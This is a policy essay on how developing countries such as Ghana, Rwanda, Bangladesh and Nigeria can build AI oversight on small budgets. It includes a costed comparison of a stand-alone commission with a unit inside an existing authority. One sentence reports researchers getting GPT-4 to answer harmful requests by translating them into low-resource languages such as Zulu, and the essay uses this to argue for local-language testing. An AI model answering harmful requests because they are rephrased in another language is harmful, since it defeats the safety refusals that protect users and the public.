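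### What governments promised and what exists

Bangladesh's interim government published a draft AI policy for comment in January 2026 (DigiBanglaTech, *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback*, 2026). The draft proposed seven regulatory bodies and an independent oversight committee, which would audit AI systems and have some of the powers of a court. According to Policy Magazine's *Bangladesh's AI Moment*, the committee needs an act of parliament that nobody has drafted, and the planned data governance authority has no starting date. A new government has since taken office, and in July its technology minister said it was still formulating the policy (The Financial Express, *Bangladesh drafting human-centric AI policy*, 2026).

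Chowdhury and Das, both former Bangladeshi civil servants, expect the data authority to start with about a dozen officials on loan from the government's technology division, most of whom know nothing about machine learning. Brazil's data protection agency also began with borrowed staff and still depends on them. The draft AI policy does include an innovation fund of 2 to 2.5 billion taka (roughly $16 million to $20 million) through 2030, but according to The Daily Star's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*, the fund is for research, development and commercialisation.

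Ghana has promised an AI office twice. According to the OECD, its strategy for 2023 to 2033 planned a Responsible AI Office that would monitor progress every quarter. The office never opened. The Ministry of Communication's new *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released in December 2025, promises an "independent, well-resourced" Responsible AI Authority. The government launched the strategy in April 2026 and committed to setting up the Authority within a year, a deadline that has not yet passed.

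A separate Emerging Technologies Bill, which would create an agency to set ethics and safety rules for AI, was still due before Parliament in November. The draft from Ghana's Ministry of Communication, *Emerging Technologies Bill, 2025* (2025), would let the agency issue regulations and directives and give the ministry a seat on its board. It is unclear whether the agency and the Authority are meant to be the same body.

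In October, Ghana's communications minister outlined a $270 million investment in AI, with $250 million for infrastructure and computing and $20 million to seed an AI fund (Ghanamma's *Sam George outlines $270m AI investment in Ghana* (2026)). The Authority's budget will therefore have to come from elsewhere unless the fund covers it.

Rwanda's Responsible AI Office did not open on time, but it would not have been an AI oversight body anyway, because it had no power to make or enforce rules. *The National AI Policy* (2023), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, placed the office inside the ministry and gave it the job of coordinating the policy. The office's tasks included tax relief for companies that train their staff and a yearly programme of AI meet-ups.

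The National AI Agency has the same limitation. The ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, called it "Rwanda's central engine for AI implementation and ecosystem development" in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*. Its mandate covers ethics and safety, but also investment, skills and helping companies sell AI. iAfrica reports that it replaces an AI Office in the ministry, so the promised office may have existed in some form without its planned mandate. On 27 October, President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to the agency, for operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)).

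Indonesia's government called for an AI ethics council in its 2020 strategy. In 2024, hackers breached the national data centre while the state was introducing facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework. No one was responsible for raising objections, though an ethics council might not have prevented the breach or the introduction of facial recognition.

China, which still classes itself as a developing country, has a working AI regulator. Its cyberspace administration, which already policed online content, applied rules to recommendation algorithms from 2022, to synthetic images and voices from January 2023 and to generative AI from August 2023. The cyberspace authorities have since registered hundreds of generative AI services. Other countries could also have an existing agency regulate one kind of AI at a time without waiting for a general AI law, though they can't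 match the Chinese agency's size and shouldn't want to copy its role as the state's censor.

### Who paid for the strategies

Rwanda's AI policy had a five-year cost of $76.5 million. The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, reported in 2023 that the government had funded or budgeted at least $1.2 million of it, or about 1.6 percent. Chowdhury and Das cite the gap as evidence that Rwanda could not afford its plans, but the $1.2 million figure dates from shortly after the cabinet approved the policy, so it is weak evidence about later funding.

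By 2026 the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, which several international partners support, had about 25 billion Rwandan francs (nearly $17 million), according to IT Edge News' *Rwanda creates National Artificial Intelligence Agency to accelerate AI adoption*. The hub develops AI projects, such as a tool that helps teachers identify struggling pupils. Donors and governments seem more willing to pay for AI than for oversight of it, probably because a new classroom tool is easier to show to voters than an inspection.

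In Nigeria, the worry is that a company's money may have influenced AI policy. Chowdhury and Das, citing the law journal Just Security, report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing the country's 2025 strategy. They also report that the strategy drew on a Google report recommending that organisations move to cloud services, which Google sells. This doesn't prove that Google's money changed the text, since a government without a large computing industry might choose the cloud anyway. But Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025) found that the Nigerian strategy had no dedicated funding and no basis in statute. A company's grant matters more when there is no public budget beside it, and $2.1 million is a small amount for a government to spend to avoid the suspicion of company influence.

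### Putting AI oversight inside an existing agency

A government can avoid the cost of a new institution by giving AI oversight to an agency it already has, as Cyprus did. Nigeria's competition commission pursued Meta without needing an AI law, and the country's data protection commission was formed from an existing bureau.

Ghana's Data Protection Commission will host the country's Responsible AI Authority at first, and after three years the government will evaluate whether to make the Authority a full commission (MyJoyOnline). The review is a good idea because the Authority will have a record to judge by then.

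The weakness of this design is that it could overload Ghana's Data Protection Commission. The country's strategy would also turn the commission into a larger authority, and the government is writing a new data protection bill to cover AI systems, automated decisions and transfers of data abroad (Marfo, 2026, *Govt to introduce new Data Protection Bill to regulate AI*). The commission could therefore have to reorganise itself, learn a new law and look after a new regulator at the same time. Brazil's agency had much more money and still fell behind on its older work when it took on child protection.

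### Borrowing experts

A country with few AI specialists can let its regulators share a pool of university and government experts, much as the EU does with its scientific panel.

In the Ghanaian newspaper article *Ghana's AI strategy left out the power sector* (Ghanamma, 2026), an energy engineer proposes a small version for electricity, a working group under the new Authority with members from the energy regulators, universities and power companies. Including the power companies is a problem because the group would be judging their software. Universities may not be fully independent either. The Responsible AI Laboratory at one of Ghana's main technical universities has research agreements that Google sponsors. In a country with perhaps a few dozen suitable experts, banning everyone with such a connection could leave almost nobody to appoint. It is more realistic to require experts to publish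 their funding and stand aside from cases that involve a sponsor.

### Relying on tests done abroad

Medicines regulators in poorer countries often rely on other bodies' reviews. Under a World Health Organization scheme, a national regulator receives the organisation's confidential assessment of a drug and aims to decide within 90 days, without repeating the laboratory work. An AI law could similarly let a regulator accept a foreign body's test report as evidence.

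Few such reports are available. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions they studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost every public evaluation body they found lacks the power to act on its results, so a country that relies on foreign tests may have no foreign decision to follow.

Companies can also give some governments less information than others. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI rules spread less easily than privacy rules did. Firms had to rebuild their data systems to comply with the GDPR, and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries. But a developer can sell the same AI model everywhere while giving full documentation to European customers and very little to anyone else. A small country could address this with a single clause requiring any company that sells a model there to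 hand over the safety documents it has already given to another regulator. Complying would take almost no extra work, so a refusal would be hard to justify.

Foreign tests also miss local problems. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and got GPT-4 to answer ones it refused in English. Newer models may resist this better, but a tester in London has little reason to test them in Twi or Kinyarwanda. Local regulators could leave the expensive general tests to others and spend their money on testing how models perform in local languages and for local patients, which a university department can do cheaply.

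### Starting with two or three sectors

Chowdhury and Das recommend that governments start with two or three sectors instead of the whole economy. Inspectors then see the same kind of system repeatedly and get better at judging it. Brazil's medical council, which wrote AI rules for doctors without waiting for a national law, is a precedent.

Ghana's electricity supply shows how this might work. Private operators are expected to take over parts of the state electricity company's work, including billing, from early 2027. The company lost 26.88 percent of its electricity in 2025, against a regulator's benchmark of 21.4 percent, so bidders will probably offer software that detects theft. A family could lose power if the software wrongly flags its meter. The Ghanaian engineer wants the contracts to let the regulator audit any model used for billing or disconnection, and to require a trained officer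 to confirm each case. Since the operators need the contracts, the state can impose these conditions without an AI law, but it would still need people who can carry out the audits.

Energy is not among the priority sectors in Ghana's AI strategy. Rwanda's policy lists healthcare, banking, online trade, transport and agriculture, which the ministry chose because AI could bring high rewards there. Such lists are a poor guide to where AI might do harm. Governments are also unlikely to include policing or welfare on a short list, since they would be inspecting themselves. A law limited to chosen sectors should therefore let the regulator issue emergency orders in other sectors.

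### A regional body

Neighbouring countries could jointly fund one team of testers. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025) proposes a Latin American AI network modelled on the Pan American Health Organization, which gives its member states technical help. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, suggest that countries recognise one another's testing tools and supervised trials, and that international funding help build capacity. Scarce computing power is a good reason to share, since Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6 percent of the American total.

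A regional body would also give small countries a voice internationally. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025), 118 countries take part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations.

The main weakness of a regional agency is how long it takes to set up. The African Union adopted a treaty to create an African Medicines Agency in February 2019. The treaty came into force in November 2021, and the agency got its first director-general only in 2025. A regional AI agency on the same timetable would open in about 2032. Agreeing to share test results takes less time than a treaty, and COMESA's competition authority shows that a regional body can take on binding powers later. Until a network has such powers, it still needs national officials to issue binding orders.

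### Powers that start when the staff do

A legislature can pass a law and delay the parts that nobody can yet enforce, as South Africa did with data protection. The EU also staged its AI Act, applying bans on certain practices from February 2025 and rules on general-purpose models from August 2025. Legislators later revised the dates for several duties on high-risk systems, as Prabhakar and colleagues describe. The technical standards that companies need for those duties were late.

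If a law sets fixed dates for a regulator's powers to begin, the powers can take effect before the regulator has the staff to use them. The law could tie each power to staffing instead. For example, the regulator could start auditing AI systems once the national auditor confirms that the regulator employs eight engineers. But a government that dislikes the regulator could then keep it powerless by never hiring the engineers. The law would also need to set a final date on which the powers begin regardless of staffing, and give citizens a right to go to court in the meantime.

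### What $3 million and 30 staff could enforce

Suppose a country has $3 million a year and 30 posts for AI oversight, and each engineer costs $70,000 a year and each other employee $40,000. It could create a commission that covers every sector and registers all high-risk systems, or set up a unit inside its data protection authority to oversee AI only in lending and electricity.

| | Stand-alone commission | Unit in an existing authority |
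|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | | |
| Management | 4 | 2 |
| Finance, personnel and IT | 6 | 0 (supplied by the host) |
| Register and impact assessments | 8 | 0 |
| Complaints | 4 | 5 |
| Investigators | 3 | 10 |
| Lawyers | 3 | 5 |
| Engineers | 2 | 8 |
| **Budget, $ million** | | |
| Salaries | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| Offices and support | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Running the register | 0.30 | 0 |
| Testing | 0.15 | 0.45 |
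| Court cases | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Travel, training and public information | 0.39 | 0.31 |

If an investigation takes two investigators, two engineers and a lawyer six months, the commission can run one at a time, or two a year, and the unit can run four at a time, or eight a year. If two engineers leave for better jobs, the commission's investigations stop, while the unit can still run three at a time.

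If a lending app seemed to reject people from poor districts, either body could demand its records and send it test applications that differ only in the address. The commission would have to drop its other case to do this. If the lender appealed and the appeal cost $300,000, the commission's court budget would not cover it, while the unit could pay and have $200,000 left.

The commission does better outside those two sectors. If the police bought faulty face recognition software or a school used a program that marked exams unfairly, the commission could at least take the complaint and open a case. The unit could act only if its host's ordinary data protection powers covered the problem. The commission would also know who uses AI, because users would have to register with it. But if each impact assessment took one person a day to read, 1,500 of them would take 1,500 of the roughly 1,760 days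 that its eight registry staff together work in a year.

Much of the difference comes from the register. If the stand-alone commission dropped the register and used its eight posts for three investigators, four engineers and a lawyer, it could run three teams and finish six cases a year. Putting the unit inside an existing authority adds only two more cases a year. A government can have an independent commission on this budget if it gives up registering everybody. It might keep a short register of the systems that public bodies use, since citizens can't avoid those.

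Under either design, a country could not test an advanced model thoroughly or force a foreign developer to open its laboratory, so it would depend on foreign reports instead.

### Whether capacity has to come before law

Rwanda is the clearest example of a country prioritising capacity. Moses Mugisha, who leads a Rwandan law students' association, writes in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to AI Governance* (2026) that about 70 percent of the content of the 2023 policy concerned skills. The reasoning is that a regulator who can't follow a risk assessment can't tell whether a company has complied. Mugisha thinks this was the right way to begin, but he now wants a binding AI law because the policy's ethical principles impose no obligations.

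One of his examples suggests that Rwanda could have acted sooner. Dealers already sell cars there with self-driving hardware, although nobody has certified the self-driving features for local use. If an owner switched them on and the car hit someone, Rwandan law would not make clear who is responsible. Rwanda's existing judges could apply a rule on who pays after a crash without needing AI engineers.

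Chowdhury and Das say developing countries should not wait, because people are being harmed in the meantime by biased credit decisions, fake sexual images and facial recognition without legal authority. The Tony Blair Institute likewise argues that inaction is not neutral. Another reason not to wait is that agencies learn by handling cases. Brazil's data protection agency was still relying on borrowed staff when it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and those staff probably learned more from defending the order than they would have from a course.

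The argument for waiting is strongest where a rule creates work that nobody can do. In 2024 India's technology ministry told companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after industry objected. If the requirement had stayed, officials would have had to assess every tool or approve tools they had not assessed. Chowdhury and Das warn that a law nobody enforces leads citizens to believe they have protection when they don't. Kenya's registration of Worldcoin looked like approval and had a somewhat similar effect.

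These positions conflict less if the duties are sorted by how much they require from the state. Telling people when a machine has made a decision about them, offering human review, keeping records and reporting serious incidents all create evidence that an ordinary lawyer can use. A legislature can impose those duties now and let people sue over them, as Kenya's courts let former Facebook moderators sue under labour law in 2024. Testing models before release and auditing impact assessments require specialists, so those duties can wait until the specialists are hired.

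Governments can regulate their own use of AI even sooner. Ghana's communications minister said in October that analysts in ministers' offices had been putting classified material into ChatGPT and Claude. The cabinet could ban this without a new agency or an act of parliament.
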